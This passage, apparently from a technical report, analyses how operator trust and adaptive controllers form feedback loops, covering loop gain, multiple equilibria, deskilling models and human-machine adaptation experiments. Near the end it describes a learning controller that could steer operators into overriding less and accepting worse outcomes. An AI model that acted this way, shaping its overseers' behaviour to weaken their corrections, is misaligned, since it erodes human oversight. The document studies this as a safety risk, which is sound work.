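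A controller with many parameters needs a matrix in place of 1 − gh. The theorem in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* could supply the test if the analyst treated the operator as part of the plant and trust as one of the plant's states. The "1" is then the direct effect of a parameter on its own retuning, and "−gh" is the indirect effect that passes through the operator. In one of the paper's simulations, the indirect matrix for a pair of parameters had an eigenvalue of −0.13, yet including the indirect effect raised the smallest eigenvalue of the total from 0.09 to 0.24. The analyst therefore has to judge stability from the eigenvalues of the combined matrix, not from the indirect part alone.

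The theorem requires the controller to learn slowly relative to changes in trust, but the reactor's controller retunes every few hours, and trust may take days or weeks to settle.

### Amplification and runaway

Each case below starts with a lasting push that would cost 5 margin points if trust stayed constant.

| Case | p | q | h | Loop gain | Margin points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sees some of the margin loss | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 9.6 |
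| Margin loss is hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 17.9 |
| Margin loss is hidden and tuning responds more to trust | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.08 | No stable equilibrium |
| Visible margin loss outweighs visible benefit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 4.0 |

In the first case, the push causes a loss of 5 points, the first pass around the loop adds 2.4, the next adds about 1.2, and the total loss approaches 9.6. Hiding the margin loss nearly doubles that total. Only the display has changed; the controller and the operator's response to good performance are the same.

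The first two cases are amplification. Trust and tuning settle, and the lost margin comes back if the push ends. The third case is runaway, in which trust and tuning keep rising after the push ends. A push in the other direction would cause runaway towards excessive caution, with trust and tuning both continuing to fall.

If both time constants are one week, the second case has lost 14 points after ten weeks and 17 after twenty, while the third has lost 32 points after ten weeks and 77 after twenty. They would look much alike in the first two weeks.

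Amplification can still cause an accident when the equilibrium is stable. In the second case, a reactor with 15 margin points left would cross its limit, so a safety case needs the margin calculation as well as the stability test.

The calculated loss also becomes less reliable as the loop gain approaches 1. If h is 10 percent higher than estimated, the loss rises from 9.6 to 10.6 points in the first case and from 17.9 to 24.0 in the second. Estimates of human behaviour are rarely accurate to 10 percent, so a loop gain of 0.72 is a reason to change the design rather than calculate the loss more precisely.

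The drop in trust caused by correcting the controller would make matters worse. Suppose each point of lost trust leads to enough extra correction to lower trust by another 0.2 points, and each point gained has the opposite effect. In the first case, this raises g from 0.6 to 0.75 and the loop gain to 0.6, so the push lowers trust by 12.5 points.

The last case has a negative loop gain, which makes the loop balancing. Operators lose more trust from the shrinking margin than they gain from the better output, so they take back part of the push. This depends on operators seeing the margin clearly and reacting strongly to it. No experiment has measured q for a plant like the reactor.

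### What time adds

Without delay, the speeds of trust and retuning affect how fast the pair settles but not whether it does. In the second case, with both time constants at one week, the slowest part of the response has a time constant of 6.6 weeks. Raising the trust time constant to four weeks increases this to 17 weeks. The final loss is 17.9 points either way.

This is true because trust and tuning each settle by themselves. In one version of Jolakoski and colleagues' model, by contrast, the two abilities affect each other in opposite directions and one loses some of its own tendency to settle. This produces a lasting cycle even without a delay.

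A delay can make a balancing loop oscillate even when both models are stable on their own. If the visible benefit has no effect on trust, only the balancing path remains. With a loop gain of −2 and equal time constants, trust and tuning would settle if the operator learned of margin losses at once. If that information arrives 1.57 time constants late, they oscillate indefinitely, completing a cycle every 6.3 time constants.

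Those numbers come from adding up the lags. At that period, trust lags an eighth of a cycle behind the warning, tuning lags an eighth behind trust, and the delay adds a quarter. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late, when the tuning has swung the other way. The gradual responses of trust and tuning also halve the effect around the loop, from a strength of 2 to exactly 1. Each swing then causes another of the same size, and a longer delay would make the swings grow.

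| Strength of the balancing loop | Delay that sustains oscillation | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | None |
| 1.5 | 2.7 time constants | 8.9 time constants |
| 2 | 1.57 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 3.1 |

The more strongly operators react to margin loss, the less delay in their warnings the system can tolerate. With time constants of a week, an operations team that reacts with strength 5 needs its warnings within about three days. A monthly margin report would make that team alternate between overriding a safe controller and trusting a dangerous one.

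This table does not apply to the net loop gain when benefit and margin loss reach the operator at different times. In the last of the four cases, the pair oscillates indefinitely if operators see the benefit at once and the margin loss 3.4 time constants later. The net loop gain there is only −0.24, so by the table it would be immune to delay, but the benefit path has a strength of 0.72 and the margin path 0.96. Of the three stable cases, this one is the best without delay and the only one that a late warning can destabilise.

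Delay can be harmful even when it doesn't threaten stability. The first case settles at a loss of 9.6 points however late the warning is. But if the warning takes ten time constants to arrive, the pair behaves until then as if the margin were hidden and loses over 14 points. A plant with 12 points to spare would fail before reaching an equilibrium it could have survived.

Experiments on handover also show that late warnings can increase tracking error. Eraslan and colleagues sounded an alert either when the aircraft's behaviour changed, 1.1 seconds later on the basis of the shrinking actuator reserve, or 5.5 seconds later. Participants took about one second to react in each case. The jump in tracking error across the change was 82, 26 and 216 respectively, on the experiment's scale. In a milder version with only three people, the timing made no clear difference. Participants took over in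 response to the alert, so the experiment measures the effect of a late warning but not the extra delay that an operator's trust in the autopilot might add.

Corrections that are too large also cause oscillation. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) treat a robot's learning from human corrections as a dynamical system. Under their condition, an update to a single parameter reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and covers less than twice the remaining distance. If the reactor's setting is 4 degrees too hot, cutting it by 6 degrees is an improvement because it ends up only 2 degrees too cold, but cutting it by 10 degrees makes the error worse by leaving it 6 degrees too cold.

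In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a person pushes a robot arm too hard to keep it away from a pitcher, and the arm alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it. They alter the learning rule in advance so that more of a person's imperfect corrections meet the condition. This is a sensible protection for the data link, but it assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout one short interaction. It doesn't deal with an operator who corrects less a month later because their trust has grown.

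### Two-way trust in a truck convoy

*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* models both halves of a feedback loop, which few papers do. Its variables are the lead driver's trust in the automated follower and the follower's rating of the driver, each from 0 to 1. At every step, each variable becomes a weighted average of its old value (80 percent) and a new score (20 percent).

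The gap between the trucks connects the two models in a loop. The follower keeps a one-second gap at the highest rating and adds up to half a second as the rating falls. The driver's score for the follower is highest when the gap matches the driver's preference, which averages 1.1 seconds. The quality of the driver's driving then rises with their trust, from 0.5 to at most 1, and becomes the follower's new score for the driver.

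According to the paper, growing trust on both sides stabilises the convoy in a state of high mutual trust. It asserts this in the conceptual discussion and illustrates it with a three-second simulation in which both trust values rise and stay high. It offers no stability proof or data from drivers.

The equations do have a stable equilibrium, but not for the reason the paper gives. With the published settings and the average preferred gap, the driver's trust settles at about 0.985 and the follower's rating at about 0.99. The loop gain there is about −0.08, so the loop is weakly balancing and mutual trust does not reinforce itself. The settled gap is already shorter than the driver prefers, so if the follower's rating rose further, the gap would shrink and the driver's trust would fall slightly.

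The loop becomes reinforcing only if the follower's rating drops below 0.8, when the gap is longer than the driver wants. Even then, the loop gain never exceeds 0.33. Because the coupling between the two sides is so weak, the model returns to the same equilibrium from any starting point. Nobody has measured the strength of this coupling in a real convoy.

A second simulation is meant to show a downward spiral. It forces the driving score down to 0.3 for half a second, and the gap widens from about 28 metres to 37 or 38. During that half-second, however, the imposed score replaces the equation that links driving to trust. The loop is open, so the simulation can't show that the loop amplified the disturbance. Once the equation is restored, both values recover.

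The more important omission is the safety margin. The equations set the gap directly and leave out braking, acceleration and the risk of collision. At 100 km/h, the high-trust equilibrium has a gap of about 28 metres, which is almost the shortest the follower allows and nearly 3 metres less than the average driver expects. High and stable trust is not evidence that this gap is safe, though it may well be for an automated truck with fast brakes.

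The paper acknowledges that relaxed drivers may drive worse instead of better. The same problem arises in the reactor, where operators check less as their trust grows. The convoy model would be a much better test of whether mutual trust makes a convoy safer if it included a separate vigilance variable and real vehicle dynamics.

### Where the linear test fails

g and h are slopes at one operating point and can be very different elsewhere. On Gao and Lee's fitted curve, one extra point of trust adds about 1.2 percentage points of reliance when trust equals self-confidence, but only about 0.24 at 95 percent reliance. If h came entirely from switching between automatic and manual control, a pair with a loop gain of 0.72 in the middle of the curve would have a loop gain of about 0.14 at 95 percent reliance. But the operator could still check less without switching modes, so a flat reliance curve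 doesn't prove that the loop is weak.

Slopes can also depend on direction. For the largest group in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, the fitted weight on worse-than-expected performance was 2.7 times the weight on better-than-expected performance. If g differed by the same factor, a pair with a loop gain of 0.48 for pushes towards hotter settings would have a loop gain of 1.3 for pushes towards cooler settings. The pair would settle after a push towards hotter settings, but trust would keep falling after a push towards cooler ones. The analyst should calculate a separate loop gain for each direction and not average the two.

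The same study illustrates the risk of estimating g from limited data. Its fitted weights for the pessimistic group, a third of supervisors, are negative, so the model predicts that they lose trust when performance improves. This more likely reflects poorly separated effects in the data than a real response to good performance. The wrong sign for g would make a reinforcing loop look like a balancing one.

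Thresholds are another difficulty, since an operator may ignore small changes and react strongly to large ones. *Extended phase space description of human-controlled systems dynamics* (2012) models a person stabilising an oscillating system. A parameter is 1 if the person acts on every deviation and approaches 0 as they ignore more of the small ones. The longest reaction time that keeps the system stable is proportional to this parameter. At 0.2 the person has to react five times faster than at 1, and at 0 the equilibrium is unstable however fast they react.

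The F-16 pilot's lever also has a threshold, because it has no effect until the actuators enter the last quarter of their range. At the reactor, q might be zero until the alarm sounds at 93 °C and large afterwards. A linear test at 85 °C would then predict runaway, while the real pair might drift up to the alarm and settle near it, with 2 degrees of margin left.

Hard bounds have a similar effect. Trust can't rise above 100, and a projection bound stops the tuning at the limit the designer set, so a runaway that would continue forever in the linear equations eventually stops in the plant. The full curves determine whether it stops before the safety limit. A pair that is stable against small pushes may also have a second stable equilibrium that only a large push would reveal.

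## Checking for more than one stable outcome

A loop gain below 1 guarantees only that the operator and controller will recover from a small disturbance. After a large one, they may settle into a different stable outcome.

Suppose that, given time, the reactor's operator reaches a trust of T = 40 + 4k when the working temperature is k degrees above 80 °C. The setting in turn depends on trust:

k = 12 / (1 + e^(−(T − 64)/6))

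This curve is flat at low trust, where the operator corrects every increase, and flat again at high trust, where the operator has already stopped checking. The two rules agree at three points. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Equilibrium | Working temperature | Trust | Margin | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 80.3 °C | 41 | 14.7 °C | 0.17 |
| Middle | 86.0 °C | 64 | 9.0 °C | 2.0 |
| Hot | 91.7 °C | 87 | 3.3 °C | 0.17 |

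An engineer who tests only the cool equilibrium will find a comfortable loop gain and a wide stability margin, but will miss that the hot equilibrium, though also stable, has a margin of only 3.3 degrees.

The middle equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts the pair from some directions and repels it in others. The combinations of trust and temperature that lead exactly into the saddle form a line that separates the two basins of attraction. If the setting starts at 86 °C and trust starts at 60, the pair is on the cool side of the line, and the setting drifts back to 80.3 °C. If trust starts at 68 instead, the setting climbs to 91.7 °C.

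A lasting push can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose a production target would raise the setting by 1.7 degrees if trust stayed constant. An engineer using the loop gain at the cool equilibrium would predict a rise of 2.0 degrees, to 82.3 °C. But once the push exceeds 1.6 degrees, the cool equilibrium merges with the saddle and disappears (a fold), so this target raises the setting to 93.6 °C. Because the outcome depends on history, an effect called hysteresis, dropping the target brings the setting back only to 91.7 °C, and restoring the cool setting takes a push of more than 1.6 degrees in the other direction.

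### A model of skill and reliance

Those two outcomes come from a curve chosen to produce them. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that two outcomes can also follow from simple assumptions about practice and forgetting. In their model, a person faces many similar tasks, doing some alone and handing others to an AI. A plant operator who gets less practice by leaving the controller on is in a similar position.

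Let s be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and let r be their reliance, the share of tasks they hand over to the AI (the paper calls this delegation). The AI has a fixed skill a.

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − r)(1 − s) − Δrs]

dr/dt = κr(1 − r) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − r)(1 − s) represents learning from practice and is larger when the person does more tasks by hand and has more to learn. The term Δrs represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks handed over and with the decay rate Δ. The second equation compares the person's expected error, (1 − s)², with the AI's, (1 − a)². Reliance rises while the AI is better and falls while the person is better, at a speed set by κ. The factors s(1 − s) and r(1 − r) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

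If reliance never changes, skill settles at (1 − r)/(1 − r + Δr) from any starting point between 0 and 1. With a decay rate of 2, someone who always hands over 20 percent of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67.

When reliance responds to performance, two corners become stable. In one, the person has full skill and hands over nothing, and in the other they have no skill and hand over everything. Between them is a saddle at:

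s = a, r = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

With a decay rate of 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle is at a reliance of 0.33. Two people who both start with a skill of 0.5 can therefore end up with very different skills. One starts by handing over 30 percent of tasks, gets enough practice to improve, overtakes the AI, and gradually stops using it, ending at full skill. The other starts by handing over 36 percent and slowly gets worse, which makes the AI look better and leads to more reliance, until they have no skill left.

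The boundary exists because skill and reliance form a reinforcing loop. More reliance never leads to more skill later, and less skill never leads to less reliance. So if one starting point leads to the low-skill corner, any starting point with the same skill and more reliance leads there too. Each level of skill therefore has a single tipping level of reliance. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that skill and reliance cannot cycle forever, so every path that starts inside the map ends at one of the corners or, if it starts exactly on the boundary, at the saddle.

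The tipping level rises with skill. With κ = 3, it is about 0.24 at a skill of 0.4 and 0.43 at a skill of 0.6. A novice can therefore tip into the low-skill basin at a level of reliance that would be harmless for an expert.

### Why better automation enlarges the low-skill basin

Raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the saddle from a reliance of 0.33 to 0.11. A better AI outperforms people at a wider range of skill levels, so more of them increase their reliance and lose practice. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never moves up as the AI improves. Someone with a skill of 0.7 who hands over 20 percent of tasks is in the high-skill basin with the weaker AI but in the low-skill basin with the stronger one.

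A better AI can also hide the problem for longer. A person who starts out worse than the AI may perform better with its help than without it. This advantage ends no later than when the same person, working alone, would have caught up with the AI. Someone starting at a skill of 0.4 would take 0.74 of the model's time units to catch up with an AI of skill 0.5, and 5.1 to catch up with one of skill 0.8.

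In another version, the AI improves along an S-shaped curve. Huang and Vishnoi treat this as a map that changes slowly, so the boundary can move past a person who was safely in the high-skill basin. On their curve, the AI's skill approaches 1, and at 1 the low-skill basin fills the whole interior of the map. If the equations hold for long enough, everyone who starts with any reliance eventually reaches the low-skill corner, although some may take a very long time.

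Huang and Vishnoi test three interventions. The simplest adds friction λ to every use of the AI, such as extra steps before handing over a task. This affects reliance in the same way as making the AI less skilled. With an AI skill of 0.8, a λ of 0.21 moves the saddle back to where it would be with a skill of 0.5. Penalizing AI-assisted work when a teacher detects it moves the boundary in the same direction, but such a penalty makes little sense in a plant where operators are supposed to use the controller.

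The remaining intervention makes people reduce their reliance twice as fast when they outperform the AI. It enlarges the high-skill basin, but only for people who are already better than the AI. People below the AI's skill see no evidence against it, so their part of the boundary does not move.

### How much depends on the reliance rule

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, reliance would go to 0 or 1 if skill stayed at any level other than the AI's. Real operators may well settle in between, as they do on Gao and Lee's fitted curve, where reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence.

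That curve can replace the second equation as a check, with trust equal to the AI's skill, self-confidence equal to the person's skill, and the decay rate still 2. There are then two stable outcomes only if the AI's skill is between about 0.24 and 0.31. At 0.28, the person's skill settles at 0.86 or at 0.12. Above 0.31 only the low-skill outcome remains, so having a single stable outcome isn't necessarily good. At 0.5, the person's skill settles at about 0.03. This is a rough calculation, not a published result, and the two models may not measure skill on the same scale. It suggests that whether a second outcome exists depends heavily on the reliance rule.

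Another assumption in the model is that human skill rises toward 1 with practice, so operators can eventually overtake any AI whose skill is below 1. But no operator can hold a reactor's temperature as steadily, second by second, as a good controller can. If human skill levels off below the controller's, reliance keeps rising and the high-skill corner disappears. Operators would then need a rule or a training schedule to make them practice manual control, because performance alone would never give them a reason to.

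A further assumption is that people know how well they would do by hand. An operator who hasn't touched the valve for a year may still feel confident. Fading skill would then make takeovers less likely to succeed without increasing reliance, so the loop would be weaker. A model of a plant needs separate variables for actual skill and self-confidence.

Some other changes to the model have less effect. In simulations with random errors in the comparison between person and AI, the chance of keeping skill still changed sharply near the original boundary. If people also learn from watching the AI, the low-skill outcome remains, but people keep more skill. For example, with an AI skill of 0.8, a decay rate of 2 and a rate of learning from the AI of 1, full reliance leaves people with a skill of 0.27 instead of zero.

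### How quickly skill fades

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) estimates decay rates from earlier studies in four domains. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, 19 experienced endoscopists detected precancerous growths 21 percent less often without the AI. That gives a decay rate of 2 percent a week, or a time constant of about 50 weeks. For airline pilots the rate is 0.2 percent a month, a time constant of roughly 40 years. The pilot estimate is weak because it treats a 38 percent failure rate on awareness tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill and assumes 20 years of autopilot use. Each rate comes from a single comparison, which leaves no data to test the fit.

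Even with this uncertainty, manual skill probably changes much more slowly than trust, so an analyst can hold skill constant, find where trust and tuning settle, then lower skill slightly and repeat. If operators become reluctant to correct the controller as their skill fades, the effect on the reactor is like that of a production push that grows by a fraction of a degree each year. The loop gain would look safe for years before the cool equilibrium disappeared.

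Park and colleagues' own model has the same structure as Huang and Vishnoi's, with an added term for social pressure:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is skill, D is reliance and K is the AI's capability. The learning rate is α and the forgetting rate is β, while γ and δ set how strongly reliance responds to the AI's advantage and to other people's use. The small constant ε lets someone relearn from zero, but very slowly. By the paper's estimate, someone who has lost all skill needs about 2,000 time units without the AI to get back to half, with the baseline values.

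For any K below 1, the equations have a stable high-skill state and a stable low-skill state with a saddle between them. The paper's best-known number, a critical capability of about 0.85, comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation, not from these equations. In the simulation, average final skill was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to noise that pushes people across the boundary early.

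The starting point probably matters at least as much. Everyone in the simulation begins with a skill near 0.8 and a reliance near 0.1. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary passes through any given starting point at some level of AI skill, so any simulation with one fixed start is likely to show a threshold. In their model, with a decay rate of 2 and κ = 3, a start at skill 0.8 and reliance 0.1 changes basin when the AI's skill reaches about 0.81. With a starting skill of 0.6, the change comes at about 0.73. In a separate calculation with the equations alone, Park and colleagues found that people who started at a skill of 0.95 stayed near full skill for every K below 1. A threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on where people start, and a plant shouldn't use it as a limit.

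The paper also simulated a rule requiring people to do some tasks without the AI. At K = 0.9, keeping 20 percent of tasks manual raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and keeping 40 percent manual raised it to 0.53. The paper describes the first result as preserving 92 percent more capability, which is correct relative to the baseline. But people started at 0.8, so they still lost more than half their skill with 20 percent of tasks manual.

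The model fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries well, with three parameters and an R² of 0.946. But the fit replaces the reliance equation with recorded internet use, so it tests only whether scores fall as technology spreads, not whether a feedback loop or second stable state exists. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

### Groups of operators

A reactor usually has several operators who see how their colleagues treat the controller. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) models people who can do a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check the answer first. Accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive to them when they see others do it.

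Biswas first reduces this to one equation for the share u of people who skip the check:

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(wu − c)))

The choice sharpness θ measures how consistently people pick the option that looks better to them. The social influence w is the extra appeal of skipping the check if everyone else does, and c is the advantage of being careful. The equation can have two stable solutions only if θw is above 4, because the loop gain, θw × u(1 − u), must exceed 1 for some u and is never more than θw/4.

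The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because c also has to be in the right range. With θ = 10 and w = 0.6, the product is 6, and there are two stable outcomes only if c is between 0.26 and 0.34. At c = 0.30, the group settles with either 7 or 93 percent of people skipping the check.

In the full simulation of 400 people, the second outcome never appeared. As social influence rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of people who checked fell smoothly from 29 percent to almost zero. Groups that started with low trust and groups that started with high trust reached the same outcome, even with a choice sharpness of 30, which brings the product of influence and sharpness to 18. Biswas attributes the single outcome to differences between people, random variation in a finite group, and an advantage of care that changes as people learn. These reasons are plausible, but removing them one at a time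 would show which of them matter.

Two stable outcomes in a simple model may disappear when its assumptions change. Biswas's fold is correct for the reduced equation but gives the wrong prediction for the fuller model it came from. Huang and Vishnoi's boundary persisted under the noise they added, but a different reliance rule would remove it in most cases. An analyst who finds two outcomes in a small model should therefore add realistic differences between operators before trusting the result. The smooth version offers little reassurance, though, because checking collapsed there too, and a gradual decline gives a plant less warning that something has changed.

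Making checks visible to colleagues was the most effective intervention in the simulation. At a strong setting, it raised the share of people who checked from 4 percent to 100 percent. Making checks easier raised that share only to 12 percent.

Models differ on whether colleagues' trust converges. Biswas proves that when people average their trust with their neighbours', using balanced weights, the group's mean stays the same and the spread does not grow. But in Renata and Lee's simulation, described in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, team members' trust moved apart over time, which they say is consistent with data from human subjects. The simulation includes each person's own experience with the automation, conversations and turn-taking. Renata and Lee suggest that structured debriefs and shared displays of the automation's performance might counter the divergence. They also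 note that most studies of teams last only hours or days.

Divergence would complicate the reactor analysis because all shifts share one controller. If the day shift corrects the controller and the night shift leaves it alone, the controller learns from both. The simulation should therefore give each operator their own trust and skill and have the operators take turns.

### Does high trust mean a stable system?

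Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model public trust in government AI together with the intensity of controversies about it. In their model, controversies reduce trust and lead to further controversies. Both equations are linear, and Lai and colleagues write the effect of one step as a matrix. They derive an exact test, under which the system recovers from a shock if every eigenvalue of that matrix has a magnitude below 1.

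People's initial trust does not appear in the matrix. It affects where the system settles but not whether it settles, so the system can be stable or fragile whether public trust is high or low. In the examples, stability depends most on how long controversies last and how strongly they reinforce themselves. As the largest eigenvalue rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the recovery time increases from about 10 steps to 100.

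The reactor's cool and hot equilibria have trust levels of 41 and 87 but the same loop gain, so a high trust rating is no evidence of stability. However, trust and stability are completely separate only in a linear model, where the slopes are the same everywhere. In the reactor example, the loop gain depends on trust and reaches 2 at the middle equilibrium. Trust also helps determine which basin the pair is in.

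A stable linear model has only one equilibrium, so it can't show whether a large shock would move the system to another. Lai and colleagues say that a shock in their model cannot move the system from one regime to another.

None of these models has been calibrated to plant operators.

| Model | What the mathematics proves | What comes from simulation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Two stable corners, one boundary, and a larger low-skill basin with better AI | Effects of noise and of AI that improves | An invented example only |
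| Park and colleagues | Two stable states for K below 1 | Threshold near 0.85, benefit of manual tasks | Skill loss in four domains, school test scores |
| Biswas | Fold condition for the reduced equation | Smooth change without hysteresis | Qualitative patterns only |
| Renata and Lee | None | Trust diverges within teams | Consistent with human-subjects data |
| Lai and colleagues | Stability test for the linear model | Effects of network shape | None |

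### Mapping the basins for a plant

The analysis should start from the plant's own model, with trust, manual skill and tuning as separate variables.

1. Choose about 11 starting values for each variable, covering everything from a new operator to a very trusting one. This gives 1,331 combinations. If the model includes delays, each start also needs a recent history, because the operator will still be reacting to old information.
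2. Run every start until it settles, which may take years of simulated time if skill changes slowly. Record the final state and the smallest margin along the way, because a run can cross the safety limit before it settles.
3. Group the runs by where they end. If neighbouring starts end in different places, test the point halfway between them and repeat. Ten repetitions locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original gap.
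4. Compare the distance from the present state to the boundary with disturbances the plant really has, such as a change of crew, a long outage or a higher production target.
5. Raise the production target in small steps, letting the model settle each time, and then lower it again. If the temperatures on the way down differ from those on the way up, the model has hysteresis.

The next step is to repeat the map with different values for the least certain parameters, usually the skill decay rate, the speed at which trust changes and the operator's response to visible margin loss. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle is at a reliance of 0.20 for a decay rate of 1, 0.11 for a rate of 2 and 0.06 for a rate of 4. An operator with a skill of 0.8 who relies on the controller for 15 percent of tasks is on the safe side of the boundary at a decay rate of 1, but on the wrong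 side at rates of 2 and 4.

The reliance rule and noise need the same treatment. Replacing the rule can change the number of outcomes. With noise, the same start near the boundary can lead to different outcomes on different runs, so the analyst has to run it perhaps 100 times to estimate the chance of each outcome to within about 10 percentage points.

If the present state falls in different basins of attraction for different parameter values consistent with the plant's data, the safety case should be based on the worse outcome.

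## What experiments on mutual adaptation show

A coupled model's prediction depends on how people respond to a machine that is also responding to them. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this response in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, using a very simple setup where a person controls one number and a machine controls another.

### A game between a person and a machine

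People who signed up online moved a cursor left or right to set a number h between −1 and 1. The machine set a second number, m, which the person couldn't see. The height of a bar on the screen showed the person's cost, and the instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The two costs were:

Person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

Machine: ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest at h = m = 0. They can't both reach their minimum at once, so game theory offers several candidates for where the pair might settle.

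At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, chooses its number knowing how the other will respond. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side acts on a correct expectation of how the other responds to changes. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding, chosen so that the follower's own best move produces the outcome the leader prefers.

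The costs in this table follow from the two formulas.

| Equilibrium | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments that differed in how the machine adapted. Each experiment had 20 participants, nobody took part in more than one, and sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes.

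### How the machine's speed changed the outcome

In the first experiment, the machine moved m a fraction α of the way towards h every sixtieth of a second. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α from 0 to 1. An α of 0.003 gives the machine a time constant of 5.6 seconds, and an α of 0.3 gives about 0.05 seconds.

The pairs settled near the Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the fastest. The average h, calculated from the reported test statistics, was about −0.18 with the slowest machine and 0.19 with the fastest, compared with predictions of −0.20 and 0.20.

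The difference arises because the machine's speed can determine whether a move raises or lowers the person's cost. Suppose both numbers are at −0.2, where the person's cost is 0.144, and the person tries −0.1. If the machine is slow, m is still at −0.2 and the cost rises to 0.149, so the person moves back. If the machine is fast, m has already followed to −0.1 and the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going in that direction.

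In the coupled reactor model's linear equations for trust and tuning, the two speeds affect how long the pair takes to settle but not where it settles. In this game, the machine's speed also helped to select the equilibrium, because participants judged a move by its result after the machine had responded. If both sides had followed the slope of their own cost with the other's number held fixed, the speeds would have affected only the settling time. If operators judge their corrections as the participants did, the calculation of the final margin should include the speed of retuning.

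The two extremes of α are weaker evidence of mutual adaptation than they seem, because only the person was learning in either case. At α = 0 the machine held m at −0.2 throughout, and at α = 1 it copied h at every update.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) show more clearly what happens at intermediate speeds in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. In the main version of their game, 30 people each played with a machine, and both players controlled two numbers. Theory predicted that the person's numbers would be −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.25 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. The median values were near −0.25, 0 and 0.25 when the machine's time constant was about 17, 1.7 and 0.16 seconds, respectively. The outcome therefore shifted gradually from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster, and was about halfway between them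 when the machine took a second or two to respond.

Isa and colleagues then tested another 30 people with an added grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what the cost would be at nearby positions. The grid moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium, and their cost rose at the middle speed. The dots were correct only if the machine's numbers stayed fixed, but a fast machine changed its numbers as soon as the person moved. A control-room display would mislead operators in the same way if it forecast the effect of a manual correction while treating the controller's settings as fixed.

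The display may not account for the whole shift towards the Nash equilibrium, because the sampling rate also changed, from 60 samples a second in the first version to 24 in the second. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it was 2.5 times slower in the second version at the same α. A slower machine also moves people towards the Nash equilibrium.

### Machines that changed their own rule

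In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine followed the rule m = Lh and adjusted the slope L after each pair of 20-second trials. In one trial of each pair, it added a small constant to m. It measured how much this changed the person's h, then set L to the value that would minimise its own cost given that response.

The theory predicts that a slope starting at 1 will reach 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30 after the first three updates, roughly halving the gap to 1.35 each time. After ten rounds, the average slope was about 1.31. The person's average h rose from near 0.20 to about 0.25, roughly two thirds of the way to the predicted 0.28, and the remaining difference was statistically clear.

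At the predicted equilibrium, the person's cost is a quarter lower than at the start, and the machine's is more than double its starting value. The machine estimated the person's response well and chose the best slope for that response, but its cost still rose because the person's response changed whenever the slope did.

In the third experiment, the machine used a cruder method that worked much better for it. Without estimating the person's behaviour, it tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own cost under each, and moved towards the slope with the lower cost. After ten rounds, the average slope had fallen from 1 to about 0.53, against a prediction of 0.45, and the person's h had fallen to about 0.04, against a prediction of 0. The machine's cost was no longer clearly different from its minimum.

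People still chose sensibly given the rule they faced, but that rule made the machine's optimum their best choice. At the predicted equilibrium, their cost is 20 percent higher than at the start. Runs with a different starting slope and with nine different target points also ended at the machine's optimum.

This third result is less secure than the paper suggests. The reported t values, effect sizes and P values are consistent with about 10 observations, although the paper reports 20 participants. With so few observations, finding no difference from the prediction gives the prediction only modest support.

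The experiment shows how a learning controller could lead a sensible operator to a worse outcome. A reactor controller that adjusted its response to overrides by comparing only output might find a response that makes operators override less. It could do this without a model of the operators or any information about their trust.

All three experiments recorded the machine's changes and the person's behaviour, but none measured trust. Participants could not hand over the task, and the tasks had no safety limit.

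### When fast learning stops people from settling

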